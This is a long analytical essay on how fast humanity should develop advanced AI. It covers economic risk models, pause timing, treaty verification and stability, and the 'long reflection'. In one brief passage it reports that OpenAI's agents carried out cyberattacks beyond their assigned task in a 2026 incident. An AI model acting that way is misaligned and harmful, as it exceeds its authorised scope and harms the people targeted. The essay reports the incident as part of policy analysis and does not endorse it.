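Wealth may also fail to produce safety. Governments might not cooperate, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems might have their values locked in before anyone realises how dangerous growth has become, in which case the systems might never take the precautions a well-informed planner would choose. Even if the wealth effect is real, it does not necessarily favour faster development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the growing value of safety in such models as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

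### How much risk is prosperity worth?

People might accept some risk for the sake of prosperity even if growth did nothing for safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines this choice. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

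Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. At first, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. They should switch the AI off when that multiple reaches ten, because avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is then worth as much to them as 10% more consumption.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to consume 55 times as much. If welfare instead has a ceiling one-sixth above its present level, and each doubling of consumption halves the distance to it, they stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. The growth rate and the yearly risk of extinction are the same in both cases.

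Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* notes an important exception in Jones's work. People might reasonably accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives. A ceiling on the value of consumption does not weaken that argument, because the benefit is longer life.

### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom develops the case based on longer lives. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to launch, launching gives people longer expected lives unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%, since

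(1 − 0.97) × 1,400 ≈ 40.

Much of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumed 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the threshold would be 33%.

When people can choose when to deploy the technology, the wait is longest if safety progress is moderate. At a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's formula gives no wait if a year of work removes 1% of the remaining risk, because so little progress isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. The wait is about nine years if a year of work removes 10%, and less than two years if it removes 90%, because the work is soon done.

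Other assumptions change the best launch date but don't usually lead to very long delays. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they would value a tenth century of life less than a few more decades. They should generally launch sooner if life afterward would be much better as well as longer.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers must work with weaker ones. Once they have it, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year. Progress then returns to its earlier pace for several years and eventually becomes very slow.

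Under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy in this multiphase model is to pause for months or a few years after the system exists but before it is fully deployed. Speeding up the earlier stage can even be worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also models a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is but can test it. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would fail a test 20% of the time. If the developer thinks a system is equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, a single passed test lowers the probability that it is the more dangerous kind from 50% to about 17%. The developer should then decide when to launch based on the test results rather than fixing a date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing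 to keep waiting when the tests go badly.

### Does the restriction to existing people decide the answer?

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves those of possible future generations for later work, so his results cannot settle what would be best for humanity in the long run.

In a simplified version of his multiphase model, the best length of pause depends heavily on the goal. Suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system first exists. Research halves it in three months and halves it again over the next year, and after that the risk falls by only 5% a year. For people now alive, the best pause is 15 months, whether their death rate is 2.5% or 0.8% a year. If the aim is for humanity to survive, with a background existential hazard of 0.1% a year, the best pause is about 20 years. For people now alive, the chance of dying during a longer pause outweighs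 the benefit of removing the last few percentage points of risk, but the longer pause is worthwhile for someone who cares about the next million years.

In this example, the restriction therefore determines whether a short or a long pause is better. It wouldn't if the background existential hazard were above about 0.26% a year, because waiting longer than 15 months would then reduce humanity's chances too. Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) found that very long delays could be best for the long-term future if they reduced existential risk.

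Existing people also differ in their interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has only about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year and can wait much longer than someone with a terminal illness. Bostrom argues that giving priority to those who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time. He answers the objection that old people care about their grandchildren by saying that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, but that reply does not cover children not yet born.

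### Safety research against a deadline

A regulator has to set rules before knowing how well safety research will work. Gan asks whether it could still promise to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe (a "risk ceiling") and to limit how late any stage of development can arrive, so that a rival does not overtake (a "development deadline").

In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company can fall at most 12 months behind that schedule. It starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

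The ceiling on hazard is about 5% a month for three companies combined. Without safety research, operating the final system would alone create about 57 times that hazard, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months even when research gets all the computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and finish within 30 months.

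Gan's solution is to learn first. For a year, the company stops making its AI more capable and devotes all its computing power to safety. At the end of that year it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original development path, a year late, using one-eighth of the total instead of half. The other seven-eighths goes to safety until development is finished.

This policy fulfills both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the central estimate, it is 2%. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the company's services.

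If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can make catastrophe more likely. One rule in the scenario cuts the share of computing power for capability research to 7.7% and raises the safety share to 25%. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because the company takes the same dangerous steps but spends longer operating dangerous systems. Making the company do its research with AI that is 21 months out of date would add 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

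If research disappoints, a ceiling makes the company slow down until its systems are safe enough. But if research is half as productive as the central estimate, one version of the ceiling puts the company 25 months behind, and a rival might overtake it. The company could predict its delay better by fixing the shares of computing power instead, but it would then be less certain how dangerous its systems would be.

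The numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and an estimate that regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan assumed that this reduction would come from a 12-month pause, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The result is that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later danger. The central estimate of how well safety research works is therefore based on a guess about how much regulation would reduce the risk.

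Gan also tests Bostrom's advice to pause late. If research productivity is constant, a 12-month safety pause works best at the very beginning, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn from the first system no longer applies to the last one, the best time to pause is about nine months in. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once, so pausing early adds little risk and avoids any danger of missing the right moment.

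### Unused computing power

The chips and better methods that pile up during a pause can speed up AI development once it resumes. AI researchers call this a compute overhang, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. Society would then have less time to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. In an extreme case, the pause might last until anyone could run a dangerous AI on a home computer.

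In Gan's model, catching up quickly can also reduce risk. After a 12-month pause at the start, the company has four times as much computing power and does research twice as fast, so it finishes only about five months late. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the company spends the pause with its first, relatively safe system and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. A similar pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because by then the company's system is too dangerous to wait with.

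This benefit relies on Gan's assumption that step risk depends on how far AI advances, not on how fast. If the step hazard per month rose with the square of the speed, taking the same steps twice as fast would double their total risk. The early pause could then do more harm than good.

How companies use the extra computing power therefore matters as much as how much they have. Under Gan's learn-first policy, the company uses it for safety research and develops new capabilities no faster than it would have originally. If an international pause collapsed, nobody could make companies follow this policy, and they might use all the extra computing power to race. A pause therefore needs rules for how development will resume that stay in force after the pause ends.

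### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Some dangers become apparent only when people use a technology, while others emerge with time and study. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing 10 units of benefit a year, and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm a year. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use, and the choice covers ten years.

Using the technology fully at once has an expected value of 20 units. If a year of study would reveal whether it is safe, waiting and then using it only if it is safe is much better, with an expected value of 72. But if the harm shows up only in use, waiting a year reveals nothing and lowers the expected value to 18. The best choice might then be to start at a tenth of full scale and expand only if no harm appears, which has an expected value of about 67.

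*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing both kinds of uncertainty. The company developing the technology knows at least as much as the regulator, but may care less about harm to others or gain more from success than society does. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology at each stage if it were in charge, sets that as the limit, and changes the limit as evidence arrives. The company can go more slowly.

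Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best possible guarantee in the worst case. If the company goes as fast as the rule allows, society gets the result the regulator would have chosen. If it holds back, it probably knows something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator doesn't have to find out what the company knows or how selfish it is. They also show that this is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always have a reason to keep to later.

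The result supports adjusting the speed over time rather than setting one permanent limit or a fixed date. But it assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit perfectly and that there is no rival company or country. It also does not give a safe speed, because the regulator's preferred path depends on how likely harm is and how quickly people would learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to cases where slowing down gives people time to reduce the danger as well as study it. The regulator then has to know how much that extra time would achieve.

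### How much safety does a year of work buy?

In timing models, the best choice depends mostly on this quantity, which is *g* in the simple model and the productivity of safety research in Gan's model. The table gives the best waiting time for a starting risk of 20%.

| Fall in launch risk per year (*g*) | Humanity's survival (*m* = 0.1%) | People now alive, at today's death rate (*m* = 0.8%) | People now alive, with Bostrom's constant hazard (*m* = 2.5%) |
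|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | 79 years | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | 30 years | 10 years | No wait |
| 50% | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Gan points out that nobody has measured this quantity for AI. It is also unclear how well methods that work on today's systems would work on much stronger ones. Dario Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current AI models than they could a few years ago. He may well be right, but he does not offer a number that a regulator could use.

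Overestimating *g* harms the prospects of people now alive much more than it harms humanity's chance of survival. Suppose humanity waits 30 years because it expects research to reduce risk by 10% a year. If the research works as expected, humanity's chance of survival rises from 80% to 96%. If the research is useless, the chance falls only to 78%, so waiting is a good bet even if the research will probably fail. For people now alive, at today's death rate, a ten-year wait raises their chance of reaching a successful launch from 80% to 86% if the research works and lowers it to 74% if it doesn't. They should wait only if they think the research is more likely than not to succeed.

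## How long might the transition take?

Published estimates of how long the transition might take range from 18 months to several centuries. They differ so much mainly because they measure different periods.

### Five answers to different questions

Ord gives the longest figure, a few centuries from the first atomic test in 1945 to existential security, as an upper limit rather than a forecast. If existential risk stayed at his estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving 380 years.

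The other figures concern AI alone. Scher and colleagues say the halt in their draft agreement could last "potentially decades", because it would end only when developers could build superintelligence safely. *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its plan, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matches top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo wants time not only for safety research but also to spread AI's benefits and to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

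Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for a much shorter delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That year or two would be added to the time AI would otherwise take to reach them.

The shortest figure is 18 months, which the AI Futures Project uses only "for the sake of example" as the time from automated coding to top-expert AI at full speed. Gan reports that the group's own forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but also give a one in ten chance that it will take more than 3.6 years in the lowest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the highest.

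| Source | Length | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | A few centuries at most | First atomic test, 1945 | Existential security |
| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | A halt takes effect | Developers can build superintelligence safely |
| *AI 2040* | About 11 years | US-China agreement, 2029 | Superintelligence, 2040 |
| Amodei | One or two extra years | Companies slow down | AI reaches critical capabilities |
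| AI Futures Project | 18 months at full speed | AI automates coding | AI outdoes top experts |

All five could be correct at once. For example, AI might go from automated coding to superhuman research in 18 months, during a dangerous period that began in 1945 and would last another century.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon". It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a skilled person would need for each. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

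In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Its original data had shown a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 (METR 2026). Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 more doublings, or just under two years at the recent rate and about three and a half at the older one. Measurements of long tasks are rough, though. In early 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take.

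The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a survey in April and May 2026. It asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

These results are compatible, since AI could do a year's worth of programming long before it mastered every office job, and a single occupation it hadn't mastered would delay the institute's milestone. But the danger might begin before that milestone, because AI that can automate AI research could speed up its own development while still doing badly at much else. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for fully automated coding between 2027 and 2030. METR's trend is therefore the more useful guide to when the most dangerous period might begin, even if 2047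 is right for the wider milestone.

### Reaching an agreement

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did not sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Three and a half years later, in September 2026, both men supported slowing down.

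The two governments that matter most did not support a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". If both held to those positions, negotiations could not start.

Ratification adds from weeks to years. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force two months after governments signed it in 1963. START I took more than three years, partly because the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime.

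Rules within one country can come sooner than an international agreement, which would require, for example, the United States and China to find auditors they both trusted. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order a pause with almost no preparation, although some of the project's other proposals might need approval from Congress. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while they wait for laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for those laws.

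### Building verification

A crude form of verification could begin quickly. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips. These devices would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. The AI Futures Project warns that if nobody prepares, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips.

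The group wants governments to develop better tools in advance. These include network taps, which monitor the data passing between chips, and modifications that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. It says engineers need to develop such hardware "relatively quickly" but does not estimate how long this would take.

We can roughly estimate how long some of the steps would take. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so adding equipment to existing ones need not take years once a design exists. New chips typically take longer, two or three years from design to mass production. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, chips made from then on would supply half of it after six months and three-quarters after a year. Work that started in 2027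 might therefore produce useful taps by 2028 or 2029, and put verifiable chips in most of the world's data centres by 2030 or 2031.

The hardest part to estimate is how long each government would take to trust the equipment. Engineers on each side would have to satisfy themselves that the other side could not tamper with a device or use it to spy on them.

### Safety research, and what has to wait for what

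The duration of safety research is even less certain. Gan's minimum of 17.2 months for a single company would double if research were half as productive as he assumes.

Much of the work can happen at the same time. Researchers can study today's AI while engineers design network taps and diplomats negotiate. How long this work takes then depends on the slowest part. If a treaty takes three years and the tools to verify it take two, faster engineering will not make the agreement happen sooner.

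Other steps have to happen in order. A verified pause needs both an agreement and working inspections. Researchers can develop some safety methods on weaker systems, but they can't test them on expert-level AI until a company has built it. If safety is the aim, companies have to wait until those tests succeed before building superintelligence.

Somebody also has to decide when the research has succeeded. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none set out conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but companies might spend the final months preparing to race. He recommends creating a new organisation at the start, which would specify the conditions for safe development after a fixed initial period.

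Finke would also let countries leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He bases the notice period on the fastest data-centre construction, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up. A short notice period makes the agreement easier to join, but a halt meant to last for decades could then end within months.

### A century in a decade

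MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent a year, but the amount of research AI can do grows much faster because companies keep adding chips and finding more efficient methods. Once AI does a large share of all research, technology could advance much faster than it ever has. Progress might not speed up as much as the amount of research does, partly because experiments and construction would still take time.

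Suppose technology had advanced ten times faster after the discovery of fission in late 1938. The first atomic bomb would have exploded after eight months instead of six and a half years. To keep pace, diplomats would have had to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, into force within about three years of the discovery. If diplomacy had kept its usual pace, the world's nuclear arsenals would have peaked less than five years after the discovery, instead of in 1986, and the treaty would have entered into force 27 years after that peak.

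This comparison slightly overstates how long diplomacy took, because diplomats did not spend all 32 years negotiating. The UN General Assembly first called for such a treaty in 1961. By then four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the danger of their spreading further was obvious. Faster technological progress would have brought that call forward too. If the first 23 years had shrunk to 2.3 and the last nine had stayed the same, the treaty would have come after about 11 years instead of 32, but still six years after the arms race would have peaked.

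### Can institutions speed up too?

A crisis can make governments act faster, but it may not make the technical problems any easier. American, Soviet and British diplomats had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on a partial ban in under two weeks. They moved so fast partly because they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

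A smaller crisis came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown. By then, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks. Companies can evidently pause briefly without a treaty, but governments reacted more slowly. Amodei had already complained in June of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" whose first measures were at least a year behind the technology.

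MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help institutions keep up by improving forecasts, advice and negotiations. AI could also help with inspections. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI auditor, unlike a human inspector, could have its memory wiped after examining a company's secrets.

The time AI saves depends on how much of the process it can speed up. Suppose a treaty takes five years, with three spent on drafting, analysis and technical design, and two on elections, votes, construction and building trust. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the whole process would take 2.3 years. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below two. The second part might also take longer, because a government would have good reason to distrust treaty advice from its rival's AI, or from any AI whose goals it could not check.

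Institutions could plausibly become two or three times faster, but becoming ten times faster would require giving up many of the checks that make their decisions legitimate.

### How long could restraint hold?

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last only until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years.

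The AI Futures Project allows China about a year to close a lead of only four to eight months. Gan explains how both figures can be true. A rival advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose its own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap. If copying contributes *u* times as much as its own research when the leader stops, the rival catches up after

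ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months,

which is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead. For a six-month lead to become 12 months, *u* has to be about 3.9, so the rival must get about 80% of its progress from copying. Nobody has measured that share. A rival that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

An agreement to pause could last longer than this, because neither side would be advancing, but Gan finds that it would get harder to maintain. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. If computing power doubles every six months, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The other country then has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

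Gan uses a simple game to work out when this would make an agreement unworkable. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer at 3.2. If the chance of getting caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth

*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2.

This equals the value of cooperating when *p* is about 32%, so inspectors do not need to catch every cheat. But as the time to respond shrinks, they need a higher monthly detection rate for *p* to reach 32%, which costs more. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. In Gan's example, this limits the detection rate to about 5.6% a month.

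| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monthly detection rate needed | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries commit to the same amount of verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even if it started six months behind, which would rule out an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

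The danger of racing can also undermine the agreement. Using the catastrophe risks from his main scenario, Gan finds that a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

These dates are illustrations, because Gan had no evidence for the values he gave the two governments. He also assumed that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. Yet in one of his simulations, a follower that cheats for three years without a response overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first. The general problem is more convincing than the dates, since it arises whenever computing power keeps growing. Governments that controlled the supply of new chips, as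 Plan A proposes, could ease the problem by making fewer of them. Without a measure like this, Plan A's five-year pause looks very long.

*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the chance of a secret project succeeding grows with time. Plan A's planners give their own agreement a 48% risk of failing within ten years. At a constant rate of failure, it would have a 72% chance of lasting five years but only a 27% chance of lasting twenty, so the odds are poor for a halt that may need decades.

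### A worked timeline

The following example puts the processes together. The dates are assumptions, chosen to show which delays matter most.

- Governments start work in January 2027. They take three years to negotiate and ratify an agreement, and inspectors are ready in two, so the agreement takes effect in January 2030.
- AI automates coding in January 2029. At full speed it would outdo top experts by mid-2030. The United States can slow its own companies for a year without losing its lead, so the agreement has to take effect by mid-2031.
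- Under the agreement, companies take two more years to reach expert-level AI. They pause there for three years of safety research, then spend a year building superintelligence, which arrives in January 2036.
- Lasting safeguards against other existential dangers take ten more years. This assumes that AI helps institutions work five times faster than they did on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, which took about half a century.

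The table's last column applies the planners' 48% risk of failure per decade to the time from the start of the agreement to the arrival of safe superintelligence.

| What changes | Safe superintelligence | Lasting safeguards | Chance the agreement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2036 | 2046 | 68% |
| Safety research takes six years | 2039 | 2049 | 56% |
| AI automates coding two years later | 2037 | 2047 | 63% |
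| Safeguards take 50 years | 2036 | 2086 | 68% |
| Verification takes five years and has to come first | Agreement is six months too late | Unknown | None in time |
| Agreement takes six years | Agreement is 18 months too late | Unknown | None in time |
| Agreement takes six years, and AI automates coding two years later | 2039 | 2049 | 68% |

Slow safety research lengthens the transition, but slow diplomacy can leave companies racing to superintelligence without an agreement. Superintelligence might then arrive sooner than in any other row, with far less reason to think it safe. Two extra years before automated coding give even a six-year negotiation enough time to succeed. This is a reason to slow down early if governments are likely to negotiate slowly, although doing so uses up some of the lead they might want later.

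Accepting inspectors before better tools are ready also helps. In the fifth row, governments miss the deadline only because they insist on finishing the tools first. They could instead start with inspectors and intrusive checks in 2030, then relax the checks as the tools became ready.

Even the first row's three-year pause is almost twice as long as Gan's example could support, so governments would need cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips. If safety research never succeeded, the pause would have no planned end, and the chance that it would collapse would keep growing.

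Measured from the first atomic test, the transition would last about 100 years in the first row and about 140 if safeguards took half a century. Both are within the few centuries that Ord thinks humanity has to complete the transition.

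## How long should irreversible decisions wait once the danger is contained?

Even when existential risk is low, humanity could still make a terrible mistake by deliberate choice, such as settling the galaxy according to values that its descendants come to regret. The long reflection that follows existential security in Ord's plan is meant to prevent this. He and MacAskill propose that humanity put off such decisions until it has worked out what future to aim for.

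### What would wait, and for how long

Ord would postpone any action that could lock in much of humanity's future. His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a wide variety of new biological forms. He doesn't rule these changes out, and told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that people might one day decide to become something other than *Homo sapiens*, but he hopes they will choose deliberately. Settling other stars is the clearest case for waiting, because nobody could catch a fast enough ship after it left, and its passengers' descendants could keep spreading.

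Much of ordinary life would go on. MacAskill describes the period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), quoted at length in Larks's *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022). Different societies would try different ways of living, and people could move between them fairly freely, giving some evidence of which societies were better. People in power could not lie or brainwash. No country could become strong enough to conquer the rest, which might require limits on population.

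The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, lists the lengths people have suggested. Ord suggested centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the researcher Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions. MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in 2018, but only "many centuries" in his 2022 book.

MacAskill's reason is that humanity might last for billions of years. In a future of one billion years, a 10,000-year reflection would be like seven hours in an 80-year life, and a million years would be like a month. This shows that a long wait could take up little of humanity's future, but not that humanity would need one. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, reports that Ord did not intend an exact proposal, and accepts that nobody could freeze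 progress for 1,000 years while people sat and thought.

### The case for waiting

People have often been confident of moral views that later generations found appalling. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* says that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that today we might take factory farming. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. Our own confidence is therefore poor evidence that our values are right.

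Philosophers also disagree about questions that would matter enormously in a large future. Suppose a civilisation could create a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 1. If a population's value is its total welfare, creating them would add a trillion units of value. On a "critical level" view, each mind instead contributes its welfare minus some threshold. With a threshold of 2, creating the same minds would reduce value by a trillion units.

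The loss from waiting seems small by comparison. Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe makes about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year. At that rate, we would lose 0.0002% of them by waiting 10,000 years and 0.02% by waiting a million.

The larger drawback is that humanity might die out while it waits, as a reader of *For A Deep Reflection* pointed out. The table shows the chance of an existential catastrophe during the reflection.

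| Existential risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The middle row is Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. The calculation here assumes that humanity would be safe as soon as it spread out. At that level of risk, a 10,000-year wait would have to make the future just over 1% better to be worthwhile, and a million-year wait would have to make it almost three times as valuable. The longest proposed waits therefore make sense only if humanity has also protected itself from natural risks.

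Another argument for waiting is that people with different goals can agree to it. Someone who wants a universe full of art and someone who wants a universe full of bliss may both prefer waiting to losing permanently. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill adds that if everyone knew nobody could lock in their values, there would be less pressure to race for the power to do so. But a group that expected to win the race would find waiting less attractive.

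### Would it take a world government?

Hanson argues that the proposal underestimates how common irreversible change is. Similar small choices by many people can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks such coordination would amount to a world government.

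He also worries that the wait might never end. People who grew up in a static society devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

In the EA Forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one of Hanson's critics accepted that a long reflection would be rather dystopian but thought the alternatives were worse, such as AI destroying humanity or economic competition changing people's values beyond recognition. He added that people seem able to live in a static society, since most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution. But if people adapt easily to a static society, they may be less likely to leave it, which supports Hanson's second worry.

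Hanson answered that he would choose an unconstrained world of emulated human brains, which he has described in a book, over an eternal long reflection. He also doubted that any limits people chose after reflecting would make that world better. The dispute is therefore partly about values, not just predictions.

Ord wants much less control than Hanson fears. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord prefers the "bare minimum" of binding international rules to a world run as one big country. Hanson's objection is a strong argument against a ban on all irreversible change, but a weaker one against a ban on a few identifiable acts, such as launching ships to other stars.

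Even a narrow ban could be hard to keep for long. Suppose 1,000 groups could launch a ship, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The ban would have only an even chance of lasting 700 years, and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks groups would be strongly tempted to break it, since the first to explore the galaxy might gain a great deal. Any group that expected another to break the ban would have even more reason to go first.

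A shorter reflection with an end date would reduce both problems. If the restrictions lapsed unless a large majority renewed them, a small group could not keep them in place by veto. But people who expected the restrictions to lapse might spend the last years preparing to race.

### Would people think well, and would they agree?

Larks worries that a static society would be bad at finding the truth. In business or war, people who ignore reality tend to lose. Without such pressures, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable to believe or help people win status. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at others' expense, and they might use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. Larks would rather have people reflect while the economy grows and humanity expands into space.

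Larks admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, so much of this objection applies only to a strict version of the proposal. Growth on Earth and within the solar system could continue for a long time without committing humanity to one direction. Expansion to other stars is different because people might discover their mistake only after the settlers had left.

The limits on powerful countries could also force a popular country to turn migrants away to avoid becoming too populous. Migration would then no longer show where people most wanted to live.

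Stocker doubts there is a single answer. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he points out that classical and Christian values have coexisted for two thousand years without anyone reconciling them. Athens valued broad political participation, Sparta valued discipline and military service, and no city could fully have both.

People may also fail to agree if there is no objective moral truth. Commenting on Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), the researcher Lukas Gloor argued that in that case, small changes in how people reflect, such as hearing the arguments in a different order, could lead them to different conclusions. Some people might never feel certain enough to stop reflecting.

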